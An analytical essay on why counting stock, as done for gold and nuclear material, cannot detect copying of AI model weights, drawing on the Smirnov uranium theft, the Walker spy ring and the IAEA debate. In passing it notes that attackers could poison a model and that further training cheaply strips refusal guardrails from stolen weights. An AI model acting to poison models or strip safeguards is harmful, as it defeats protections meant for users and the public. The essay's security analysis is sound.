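# Custody of AI model weights: why counting physical stock fails, and what control of chips can do instead

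## What custody accounting assumes, and what model weights are

Custody accounting means recording what one holds and where, and checking that record against the stock to detect losses. Banks do it with bullion, pharmacies with opioids, and the operators of nuclear plants with uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civil plants to make them. Since 2023, the heads of some leading AI companies have cited the IAEA as a precedent for governing AI. A thief would most want the file containing such a company's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whether anyone can keep custody of that file as a bank keeps custody of gold depends on what custody accounting assumes.

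### A vault, a list and a recount

Suppose a custodian keeps forty gold bars in a vault and lists each bar's serial number, weight and shelf. She locks the bars in crates and puts a numbered seal on each crate, so she does not have to weigh the contents again while the seal is intact. Once a month she and a colleague open the vault, check the seals, count, and compare what they find with the list. If someone has taken bar 17, the list will have an entry with no matching bar. The custodian then knows which bar is gone, how much it weighed, and that it was taken after last month's count, but not who took it.

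IAEA safeguards have the same parts under other names. Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial intelligence and its convergence with nuclear safety, security and safeguards* lists them as nuclear material accounting (the list), containment and surveillance (the seals, with cameras added), and inspection (a recount by an outsider). Much nuclear material is powder or liquid, which can't be counted like bars, so operators measure it and calculate a material balance, which is what they had plus what they received, minus what they shipped and what they have left.

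Accounting means knowing what is in the vault. Deciding who may open it and touch the stock is control, which includes locks, guards, background checks and a rule that two people must be present. A bank with excellent locks but no list of its bars could lose one and never find out. If it kept a perfect list but had no locks, it would lose bars often, though the custodian would know about each loss.

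The difference matters most with insiders, because they already have authorised access. A two-person rule may hamper them, but much of what deters them is the prospect that the next count will reveal a shortage and that only a few people had been inside.

The recount works because of four facts about gold, so ordinary that no custodian would think to write them down:

1. A bar cannot be in two places at once.
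2. A bar has a location, and the custodian can go there and look.
3. Taking a bar leaves a gap.
4. Moving a bar takes time and physical access.

Because a bar cannot be in two places, a custodian who finds bar 17 on its shelf knows, without checking anywhere else, that no thief or foreign government has it.

### What weights are, and why there are so many copies

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with an enormous set of stored numbers, and uses the result to pick the next piece of text. The stored numbers are the weights. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation, on protecting weights, describe them as "a very, very long series of numbers", often billions and sometimes trillions. The developer produces the weights through training, in which software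 processes vast amounts of data and gradually adjusts the numbers. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so someone who steals the weights avoids the larger expense.

Weights are stored as an ordinary file or a folder of files. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

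A model can answer users, though, only when its weights are in the working memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. If each chip has 250 gigabytes of memory, a two-terabyte model needs eight chips just to hold its weights. Eight chips can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a developer with millions of users loads copies of the weights onto many such groups of chips, often in several data centres. Researchers load further copies to test or modify the model. Ordinary chips compute on unencrypted numbers, so even a developer who keeps the stored file encrypted has to decrypt it for use.

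Nuclear fuel also has to leave storage before it can be used, but when an operator moves a fuel rod to the reactor, he records its new location and the number of rods stays the same. A developer routinely makes more copies of a model's weights to put it to work, and an insider's unauthorised copy is the same kind of copy as these.

Copying breaks the custodian's assumptions. The weights of a widely used model are in many places at once, so the rule that an object cannot be in two places fails even when nothing has been stolen. A recount therefore can't rule out theft, because a custodian who finds the weights on the right server still doesn't know whether there is also a copy on a laptop abroad.

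Custody accounting's assumption about location holds up slightly better for weights. Every copy is stored on some device, and a developer can record which one. But the record covers only the copies somebody chose to list, and the custodian would not know where to look for a stolen one.

Stealing model weights also leaves no gap in the stock. According to SecurityWeek, skilled outside attackers can get in, take the weights and leave without altering the original file, and the developer may never find out. Theft is easier for an insider, who doesn't need to break in.

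The assumptions that theft takes time and requires physical access fail only in part for model weights. An employee with remote access can start a copy without going near the data centre, but two terabytes still take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, and a little under half an hour at ten. This delay is the only one of the vault custodian's safeguards that remains, and proposals to cap the data leaving a developer's systems depend on it.

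So protecting weights depends mostly on control. RAND's recommendations, as SecurityWeek reports them, are mostly of this kind and include limiting who and what can reach the weights, hardening those routes against theft, and using hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected enclave. In its report, RAND lists almost forty distinct methods of attack and estimates that some of the necessary defences could take five years to deploy.

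### Taking, using and altering

An insider at an AI developer can do three different things with the weights, and they call for different defences.

Someone with access to a model's weights can copy them. That person, or anyone given the copy, can then run the model on other chips where the developer cannot see it, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

He can also use the model without permission while the weights stay where they are, for instance by running it on his employer's chips for a private purpose. This uses chip time and leaves entries in whatever logs the developer keeps, and it stops when somebody closes his account.

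He can also alter the weights. SecurityWeek describes attackers who would "poison" a model to make its outputs wrong, for example to disrupt a factory that relies on it. A check similar to the vault's recount works here. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. A developer who recalculates the hash and compares it with the recorded value will spot tampering. This check can't detect copying, because copying doesn't change the file.

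A thief who copies a model's weights can then alter the copy. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that further training on new data removes these guardrails easily and cheaply. The developer's fingerprints will all still match, because only the thief's copy has changed. The discussion below concerns copying.

### The dispute over the IAEA as a model

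On 22 May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far beyond human level. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and levels of security. Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman also named the IAEA as a precedent in his testimony to the US Senate that month.

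Altman has kept to the idea. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that he had told staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. 龙玥's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese account of that report, adds that one was an IAEA-like body to enforce safety standards, and that Altman leaned towards it. Another, which he associated with Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, was to pool the leading laboratories on the model of CERN, the European physics centre.

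Hassabis's support for the nuclear precedent is looser. According to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), when an interviewer asked him whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution, with the IAEA as a guiding example. In July 2026 he published a detailed plan modelled instead on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body of independent experts, with money from the leading AI firms, that would have up to 30 days to test a new model before release. By September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create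 an AI standards body* (2026). Testing before release helps a regulator learn what a model can do, but not who has a copy.

Critics of the nuclear model combine several objections, most of which have nothing to do with copying. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, first published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that June, grants that safeguards give real confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material. He objects on political grounds that states built the nuclear regime because they agreed on the danger, whereas nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Later that month, Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI and that fear of such a risk was drawing attention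 from harms already happening.

Claims of that sort depend on evidence, which can change. By July 2026 Hassabis was calling the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model a "warning shot". Stewart's condition is harder to meet, though, because the US, the EU and China had at times diverged in how they regulated AI, as the Los Angeles Times noted in the same article.

Horowitz and Kahn draw three contrasts between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI is general-purpose, while the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is a weapon. Second, AI's strategic value rises by degrees, while a state either has the bomb or does not. Third, AI has no "excludable" input, one that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else, as they can with plutonium and enriched uranium. As part of this third contrast, they argue that technical knowledge "can be copied and shared indefinitely",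 that trained models are software, and that companies have commercial reasons to spread them widely.

Afina and Lewis approach the problem of copying through detection. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off distinctive signatures, so inspectors can expose a secret programme from tiny traces. Software is intangible, and they conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for it. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* also raises intangibility. It is a short digest of an article that appears to be Stewart's, though it does not name him. Klyman and Piliero write that it is fairly easy to notice reactors, fuel or centrifuges crossing borders, but very hard to stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

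These authors are mostly thinking of states, or of models that companies publish on purpose. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applies the objection to insiders. "All it takes is one person to leak the model," he told CyberScoop.

The copying objection is the strongest of the objections because copying a file leaves the original in place. Even if every government agreed that AI could end civilisation, a recount of the weights would still miss a stolen copy. But the objection is narrower than its proponents suggest. It applies to an inspectorate that tries to count models, not to one that audits developers' security. Nor does it rule out borrowing from the IAEA's double task of promoting a technology while controlling it, which Law and Ho examine for lessons.

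OpenAI's 2023 proposal suggested tracking computing power and energy use, not counting models. Among the critics, Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute, the chips needed to train and run a model. Horowitz and Kahn doubt even that, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China.

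## Nuclear material: how a balance shows a theft, and how one insider escaped it

Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, as stealing gold does. Whether the custodian notices the loss depends on how accurately the plant can measure what remains, and plutonium dissolved in a tank of acid is hard to measure.

### Numbered objects and loose material

Some nuclear material comes as separate objects, such as finished fuel assemblies or numbered cans. Operators track these by item accounting, checking their numbers against a list as the vault's custodian does. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats accounting as the fundamental safeguard, and seals and cameras as important complements to it.

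Much of the material that worries inspectors is loose. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium that formed in it. A fuel factory mixes oxide powders and presses them into pellets. Accounting for such material, called bulk accounting, depends on weighing, sampling and chemical analysis. The operator draws a boundary around part of the plant, measures everything that crosses it, and from time to time measures everything inside. The material balance is then:

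> material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 540 kg, so its books show 60 kg. If the staff measure only 57 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. A thief may have it, but it may also be stuck inside the equipment, or the scales may be slightly off. With sealed items, the IAEA normally expects the difference to be zero. With loose material, it expects some difference every time, and sometimes a negative one, when the plant measures more than its books show. The IAEA treats a shortage as an estimate of how much a thief could have taken, not as proof of theft.

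"Shipments" in this formula covers everything that reduces the recorded stock, including waste and processing losses. If someone steals material and records it as a loss, the balance shows nothing missing.

Who might falsify the records depends on whom the accounts are meant to catch. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, distinguishes a country's domestic safeguards from the IAEA's. In domestic safeguards, the plant looks for losses and thefts, and nobody considers whether the plant itself has falsified the records. IAEA inspectors do consider it, because the state they are checking may be the thief, so they remeasure a sample of the operator's items. An AI developer worried about its own staff is in the plant's position, and has to decide whether to trust its record-keepers.

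### The smallest loss a balance can find

Every measurement in the balance has some error, and the errors combine into an error on the result. The standard deviation, sigma, describes the typical size of that combined error. If nothing is missing, repeated balances scatter around zero in a bell curve, and about two-thirds of them fall within one sigma of zero. If sigma is 10 kg, measurement error alone could easily explain a balance that shows 6 kg missing.

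To turn a shortage into an alarm, the IAEA had to decide how large a loss matters and how often it could accept being wrong. In 1977 an advisory group of technical experts gave it numbers, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections rather than as requirements (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The group measured losses in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to at least 20%).

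Inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it is still in used fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched or natural uranium. The usual goals for the balance are a 95% chance of detecting the loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing.

From these two percentages one can work out how large a theft has to be:

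1. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 sigma above the average. To keep false alarms to 5%, the plant must therefore ignore any shortage smaller than 1.645 sigma.
2. If a thief takes exactly 1.645 sigma, the measured shortage will scatter around that value. Half the time it will fall below the threshold, and nobody will hear an alarm.
3. To be caught 95% of the time, the loss must be large enough that only 5% of results fall below the threshold. That takes another 1.645 sigma.

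The total is 3.29 sigma, or about 3.3.

Now take a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and suppose that the error on its annual balance is 1% of that amount. Sigma is 80 kg. The smallest loss that meets both goals is 3.3 × 80, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. The plant would raise an alarm only at a measured shortage of 132 kg or more, and its chance of doing so depends on how much is really missing:

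| Plutonium really missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

Stealing enough for one bomb would raise the chance of an alarm by one percentage point. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% confidence, the plant would need an annual error of about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the 1% assumed here.

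Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published nearly the same calculation in 1990. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Miller applied it to the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Miller took the 1% error that the IAEA then expected of reprocessing plants, assumed one full stocktaking a year, and got 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. His figure implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg, which explains why he got 246 kg rather than 264 kg.

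Lyman describes the 246 kg as the amount a theft must exceed before anyone could be 95% certain it had happened. That slightly overstates the threshold, since a measured shortage of half that size would already set off the alarm. But this doesn't change Miller's conclusion that the IAEA could not meet its own goal at a plant of this size.

### Replies to Miller

According to Lyman, the IAEA had already acknowledged that inspectors could not detect the loss of one significant quantity at such plants, and had adopted a looser standard based on what the instruments of the day could find. The agency's revised 1991 criteria omitted the looser standard. Lyman notes that some people saw its removal as a tightening, and suggests that it may also have served to hide an embarrassing number.

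He would prefer inspectors to accept more false alarms, as airports do, but the gain would be limited. Even if the plant in the example raised an alarm at any shortage, and so had a false alarm in half of all years without a theft, a loss would have to reach 132 kg for the plant to be 95% sure of detecting it.

Closing the balance more often is more promising. Over one month the same plant handles about 667 kg, so a 1% error gives a sigma of 6.7 kg, and the detectable loss falls to 22 kg. This leaves out errors in measuring what is still in the tanks and pipes, which would raise the figure. Monthly balances are a large improvement for detecting a theft that happens all at once, although 22 kg is still nearly three significant quantities.

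Monthly balances are no better than a yearly one at detecting a slow theft. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, from Sandia National Laboratories, summarises work by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech on losses spread over many periods. The best test for such a loss is a single balance over the whole time, and dividing the year into months may even lower the chance of detection. Dividing the plant into smaller areas has the same drawback, although both methods can help the operator tell when and where a loss occurred. A thief who took those 22 kg evenly over a year would remove less than 2 kg a month, and each month's shortage would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

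Japan's government has replied that inspectors also have seals and surveillance, not just the balance. *Data*, a review of Japan's plutonium stocks in 2004 by the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, reports this reply and argues that the balance is still the core of the system. It adds that a shortage too small to matter in any one year may exceed a significant quantity over several years.

The government's reply is stronger when the other evidence comes from inside the process. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German reprocessing plant, which ran from 1971 to 1990, where inspectors copied readings from the charts of 25 tanks. They could check the operator's account of what had moved and when against these readings, and to deceive them an operator would have had to falsify several charts consistently. At Rokkasho the IAEA built on this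 with more measurements of its own, automatic monitoring of the solutions, and accounts that it could update almost continuously. A thief there has to get past all of these as well as the balance, whereas Miller's figure of 246 kg applies only to the balance.

How well such systems work in practice is another matter. Lyman collects several cases:

- At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the shortage had reached about 69 kg. The operator's instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg had gone. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group made the shortage public. It then spent $100 million, and two years later reported that less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for.
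- In 2003 Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than its suppliers were thought to have sent. A few months later it attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known those amounts so precisely.
- At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a feed pipe leaked dissolved fuel for about eight months before anyone noticed. The leak held an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The first sign of it came in March 2005 from the staff who kept the plutonium accounts, ahead of any safety instrument, and the plant confirmed it a month later.

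Thorp is the closest to a fair test, because material really had leaked from where it should have been. The accounts did reveal the loss, but far too late to stop a thief. In 2001 the plant's owner and the European inspectorate had jointly said that the plant's near-real-time accounting was fully operational. After the leak, the owner wrote that the system was meant for overall balances, not for tracking material as it moved.

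A thief's customer would need much less than eight months to use the material. Cochran calculates that in 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks the significant quantities are about eight times too high. If he is right, the 264 kg would be enough for more than 250 bombs.

Even a balance this crude puts an upper limit on what a thief could have, which recounting model weights cannot do. If the plant in the example finds no shortage, nobody has taken a tonne of its plutonium.

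### Leonid Smirnov at the Luch plant

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole highly enriched uranium from the plant for months without his employer noticing. Luch carried out research on reactor fuel. Potter and Sokova (2002) call it the first theft in the former Soviet Union to matter for the spread of nuclear weapons. Smirnov described the theft in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong.

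Inflation had destroyed the value of the insider's salary, and he wanted a new refrigerator, a gas stove and repairs to his flat. He had no plan to arm anyone. He had read a newspaper story about people who stole 1,200 grams of uranium and decided to take about as much.

He told Frontline that he weighed the uranium and kept the accounts for it himself. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he tipped some uranium powder into a small glass vial, wiped it clean, wrapped it in paper and put it in his pocket. The gates had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched bags. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony. The next day he took the empty vial back to the plant and threw it in with waste for burning.

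He took 50 to 70 grams each time. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, puts the number of thefts at 25 to 30, which fits the total of 1,538 grams that investigators found. The uranium was enriched to about 90%, so it held at most 1.4 kg of uranium-235, roughly an eighteenth of a significant quantity. An IAEA inspector who met every detection goal would have had no reason to notice the loss.

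His employer, Luch, missed the theft because of how it treated losses, though it could have set itself a much stricter goal. Some uranium always spills, sticks to equipment or washes away, and Luch allowed for "irretrievable losses" of about 3%. Smirnov kept the real losses well below that by working neatly and gathering up what others would have lost, and he took around 1% a month. In PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, he said the whole 3% could have gone missing without suspicion. Camp puts the total theft at 1% of the plant's material. On her figures the plant handled about 150 kg, so its 3% allowance came to 4.5 kg, three times what he took.

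Smirnov hid his theft within an allowance that somebody had chosen, and he was the person who reported how much of it the plant had used. Measurement error had little to do with it, unlike in the example of the reprocessing plant, where a thief can escape notice because nobody can make the scales accurate enough. Miller's calculation assumes that the entries are honest and merely imprecise, so it doesn't apply to a thief like Smirnov.

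Police caught Smirnov by accident. He went to Podolsk railway station with the uranium in lead-wrapped containers, on 9 October 1992 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*. He planned to leave it in a luggage locker in Moscow while he looked for a buyer. At the station he stopped to greet some drunken neighbours, who had stolen storage batteries from the factory where they worked. Police came for the neighbours and took Smirnov too. He told the officers what was in his bag because he was afraid they would open the containers and spill the uranium.

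Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different version, in which police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. In both versions, nobody had noticed that the uranium was missing. Smirnov remembered the day as a Friday, and 9 October 1992 was a Friday, which slightly supports his memory. The court gave him three years' probation.

Camp, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, thinks that a rule against working alone, better security at the gates and a stronger security culture would have helped to detect the theft, or might have prevented it. She also recommends basing the permitted loss on the amount a terrorist could use, which may be only grams. The first three measures are forms of control, and the rule against working alone would have helped most, since the insider took uranium only when nobody was watching.

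### Thefts that no custodian noticed

Smirnov was typical of nuclear thieves in being an insider. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone stole loose material without the custodian knowing that any was missing. Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were responsible for these as well.

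The inference is reasonable, since an outsider who breaks in usually leaves signs, but it is unproven. Nobody knows how many thefts remain undiscovered. The thefts that went unnoticed at the time came to light only because the material turned up somewhere else, as Smirnov's did at a railway station.

Bunn and Sagan use him to show the limits of background checks. He was a trusted employee of many years' standing, and no check on his past would have predicted that prices would outrun his wages. They have a warning about two-person rules as well. In 2004 the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland needed two managers to open its vault, so robbers took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million. (Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part, and a court acquitted him.)

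An operator can also get used to unexplained losses. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 1980 that the Savannah River plant in South Carolina had accumulated a net shortage of plutonium over many years, and that the Department of Energy assumed none of it had been stolen. The auditors thought someone could take enough for a weapon without being detected. Expectations of nuclear accounting were already low when the IAEA was founded. According to the Nuclear Policy 101 teaching slides (2025), speakers at US congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that as much as 10% of nuclear fuel production could easily go unaccounted for, even under strict inspection.

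Insiders have stolen nuclear material despite physical custody, so that custody is less perfect than critics of an IAEA for AI sometimes imply. It would be unfair to reject a scheme for protecting weights because an insider might beat it too. But the theft at Luch did leave the plant with 1,538 grams less uranium, and a stricter plant with better scales could have found the shortage. The thief also needed about 25 trips, any of which might have gone wrong, while an employee copying a model's weights needs to succeed only once.

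The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) lists accounting staff among the possible insiders. It recommends that operators combine accounting with guards, access rules and monitoring so that each covers gaps in the others.

### Iraq, and material that nobody declared

A balance covers only material that appears in somebody's books. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections of the nuclear material it declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium at sites it had not declared.

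Inspectors now distinguish correctness, whether what a state has declared is true, from completeness, whether it has declared everything. A material balance tests correctness, since it compares the books with the stock in places the inspector knows of, but it can't rule out stock elsewhere. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list the ways a state might get a bomb and note that traditional safeguards were meant to detect only one of them, the diversion of material from declared sites.

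The IAEA responded with a reform called Programme 93+2, and in 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its existing safeguards agreement. According to Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, a state that signs must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. Inspectors can visit suspect sites at short notice and investigate whether the state is doing anything it hasn't declared.

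Inspectors also gained a new technique. Enrichment plants shed tiny particles of uranium, and a laboratory can tell from a swab of dust how enriched the uranium is. Miller strongly doubted balances, but in Cochran's paper he credits this sampling with greatly improving the IAEA's ability to catch illicit enrichment inside declared plants since 1995. He is much less hopeful about finding hidden plants. A centrifuge plant that could make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year might fit into 500 square metres and use less electricity than a small factory. It runs under vacuum, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that even the Additional Protocol could not guarantee finding every undeclared activity.

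The accounts of declared material still help inspectors check whether a state has declared everything, because a secret plant needs uranium. If inspectors can show that none has left the declared sites, the state would also need a secret mine or supplier, which they could look for. Accounts of declared model weights don't help in this way, because making an undeclared copy leaves the declared ones intact.

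## Copied cipher keys and copied hacking tools: two insider thefts in which nothing went missing

During the Cold War the US Navy numbered its cipher keys, made sailors sign for them and checked them against an inventory. The keys were printed on paper, so an auditor could count the sheets, but anyone with a camera could copy what was on them. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, and the men he recruited sold copies to the Soviet Union for more than seventeen years, and the inventory checks never exposed them.

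### What the Navy counted

A cipher machine scrambles a message according to a setting called the key, and only a machine with the same key can unscramble it. From 1963 the Navy scrambled much of its radio traffic with a machine called the KW-7. Operators changed its key often, so the Navy sent them the keys in advance, on printed lists or cards.

To read the traffic, an eavesdropper needed both a cipher machine and the right keys. The armed services knew the Soviets could get machines. The services had lost 30 in Vietnam, a retired Navy communications officer recalled in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Decade of the Spy*. In January 1968, North Korea captured the spy ship USS *Pueblo* with a working KW-7 on board. The services assumed the Soviets still could not read the traffic without the keys.

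The Navy guarded its cipher keys closely. Under the routine it was still teaching years later, every key list had a title, an edition and an accounting number. A radio room signed for what it received, and at each change of watch the incoming supervisor checked the material against an inventory and reported any discrepancy. When a key expired, the man responsible for it had 72 hours to destroy it, according to a once-secret history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codes agency, published by the National Archives.

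Walker copied the cards and then destroyed them on time. The Navy's records correctly listed each numbered card as received, kept in the safe and sent for destruction. Even the most careful audit would have found nothing wrong, because Walker had no shortage to hide. Smirnov, by contrast, had to keep his uranium thefts at the Luch plant within the allowance for losses.

The accounts also treated expired keys as no longer important, though they were still very useful to the Soviets, who could record encrypted messages on tape and read them months later, once the keys arrived. Walker said that he sold mostly old lists, which the Navy guarded much less closely, and that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, advised him to avoid future ones. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) notes that few commentators are likely to believe him, and the first list he sold did give settings for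 the following month. But the NSA's history also describes the operation as built around used keys, so he was probably telling the truth about most of this.

In 2005 Laura Heath, a US Army major, wrote a master's thesis on how Walker had defeated the Navy's system for broadcasting orders to its ships. Her abstract, which Whitecaps' *Master's Thesis* (2005) reproduces, concludes that far too many people had access to the keys and that the audits were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". Several former Navy radiomen, in comments on Schneier on Security (2005), said she had named the wrong machine, since the KW-37 carried the fleet broadcast and the KW-7 carried two-way traffic. One of them added that Walker had sold keys for the KW-37 too. The mistake does not affect her point about audits, because the Navy could not detect copying of either machine's keys by counting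 them.

Security controls and the bulk of paper and film slowed Walker down. In Norfolk, Virginia, he used his status as a military courier to carry documents to his room, where he photographed them with a miniature camera. He estimated that photographing just 20 messages from each watch would have used more than 100 rolls of film in six months, but at first everything he left for the KGB had to fit inside one soda can. At a later post in San Diego, he had to get papers past several checkpoints staffed by Marines. When his security clearance needed renewing, he forged the paperwork with a rubber stamp from a local shop.

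"K Mart protects their toothpaste better than the Navy protects their top secrets," Walker told a television interviewer. He was right about the physical security, but K Mart also had the easier job, because a stolen tube of toothpaste is missing from the shelf, while the Navy still had the cipher keys Walker copied.

### How the FBI found Walker

The NSA's one early warning came from intelligence about the buyer. In the late 1960s the KGB set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, and the NSA received information that twenty of the KGB's agents were working on North Americans. An internal study concluded that the keys were highly vulnerable, and NSA staff reasoned that the Soviets were unlikely to make such an effort if they were getting nothing from it. The staff could infer that somebody was probably selling keys, but not who it was or which keys were being sold.

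Walker's wife Barbara knew about the spying within about a year. She found a grocery bag full of classified documents at home, and he admitted what it was for and took her along on one of his deliveries. She told the FBI only in November 1984, years after their divorce. The agent who interviewed her noted that she drank a large glass of vodka during the interview, decided that her claims needed no follow-up, and sent his report to the files. A month later a supervisor found it in a routine check of inactive files and passed it to the Norfolk office. The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, after he had left 127 classified documents by a country road for the Soviets to collect. His son Michael had taken them from the aircraft carrier he served on.

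John Walker's main recruit, a radioman named Jerry Whitworth, wrote anonymous letters to the FBI in San Francisco in 1984, offering to tell what he knew, and then lost his nerve. The FBI couldn't trace him. Robert Gates, then President Bush's deputy national security adviser, said the backbone of American counterintelligence was persuading people working for the other side to switch. The U.S. Naval Institute found that informants had exposed a substantial number of the spies caught in the 1980s, and that angry wives or the spies' own stupidity had exposed most of the rest. This covers only spies who were caught, so it doesn't show how many others the Navy's accounts missed.

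The Navy also couldn't learn from the accounts how much it had lost. A Soviet defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, claimed that the KGB had thousands of people working on the material and had decrypted over a million messages. In 1994 a Russian who said he had run the work put his staff at 25. The NSA's historian thought it possible that the Soviets had used only a fraction of what they could have read. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* likens the theft to Britain's reading of German naval messages in the Second World War, and dates Soviet access from 1967 to 1984.

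### What changed after the arrest

Within months the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, ordered new restrictions on who could handle cipher material. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Pentagon had dropped similar controls in 1975 because they were too burdensome to maintain for hundreds of thousands of workers.

Officials also turned to the two-person rule. A retired Navy cryptologist, commenting on the blog Schneier on Security, recalled that most safes for cipher material became a safe within a safe. One group of staff had the combination to the outer lock, another had the combination to the inner one, and somebody from each group had to be available at all times, which he called a scheduling nightmare. He dates the change to the period after Walker's arrest. The NSA's history mentions a 1988 decision to "emphasize" two-person control, which suggests that the rule already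 existed in some form and was spreading.

This rule would have made it much harder for Walker to photograph cards alone, but it would have done less against two accomplices with different combinations. Walker and Whitworth were both radiomen, and Whitworth later held Walker's old post on the supply ship *Niagara Falls*, which carried several months' worth of key lists for other ships. If they had served there together, each could have opened a lock for the other.

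Other reforms made keys harder to copy or reduced how much a thief could read with a copy. The Defense Department developed key lists that copying machines could not reproduce. The NSA promised to deliver a newer machine, the KG-84, sooner. It could take its keys electronically, so clerks would have fewer printed keys to photograph. The NSA also pressed the Navy to send less traffic over each network, and the Navy split its two ocean-wide networks into four, so that a thief who copied the keys to one would get fewer messages.

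None of these reforms improved the count. The Navy and the NSA could not detect a copy once somebody had made it, so they worked on preventing copies and limiting the damage.

### Joshua Schulte and Vault 7

Thirty years later, a CIA software developer stole a copy of a collection of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA did not find out until WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, announced that it had them.

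Joshua Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which breaks into foreign computers. For a time he was also an administrator of a server on which the developers built their tools. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* reports that managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after he had a dispute with a colleague, and that in April he used his administrator powers to regain control of a project he had lost in the move.

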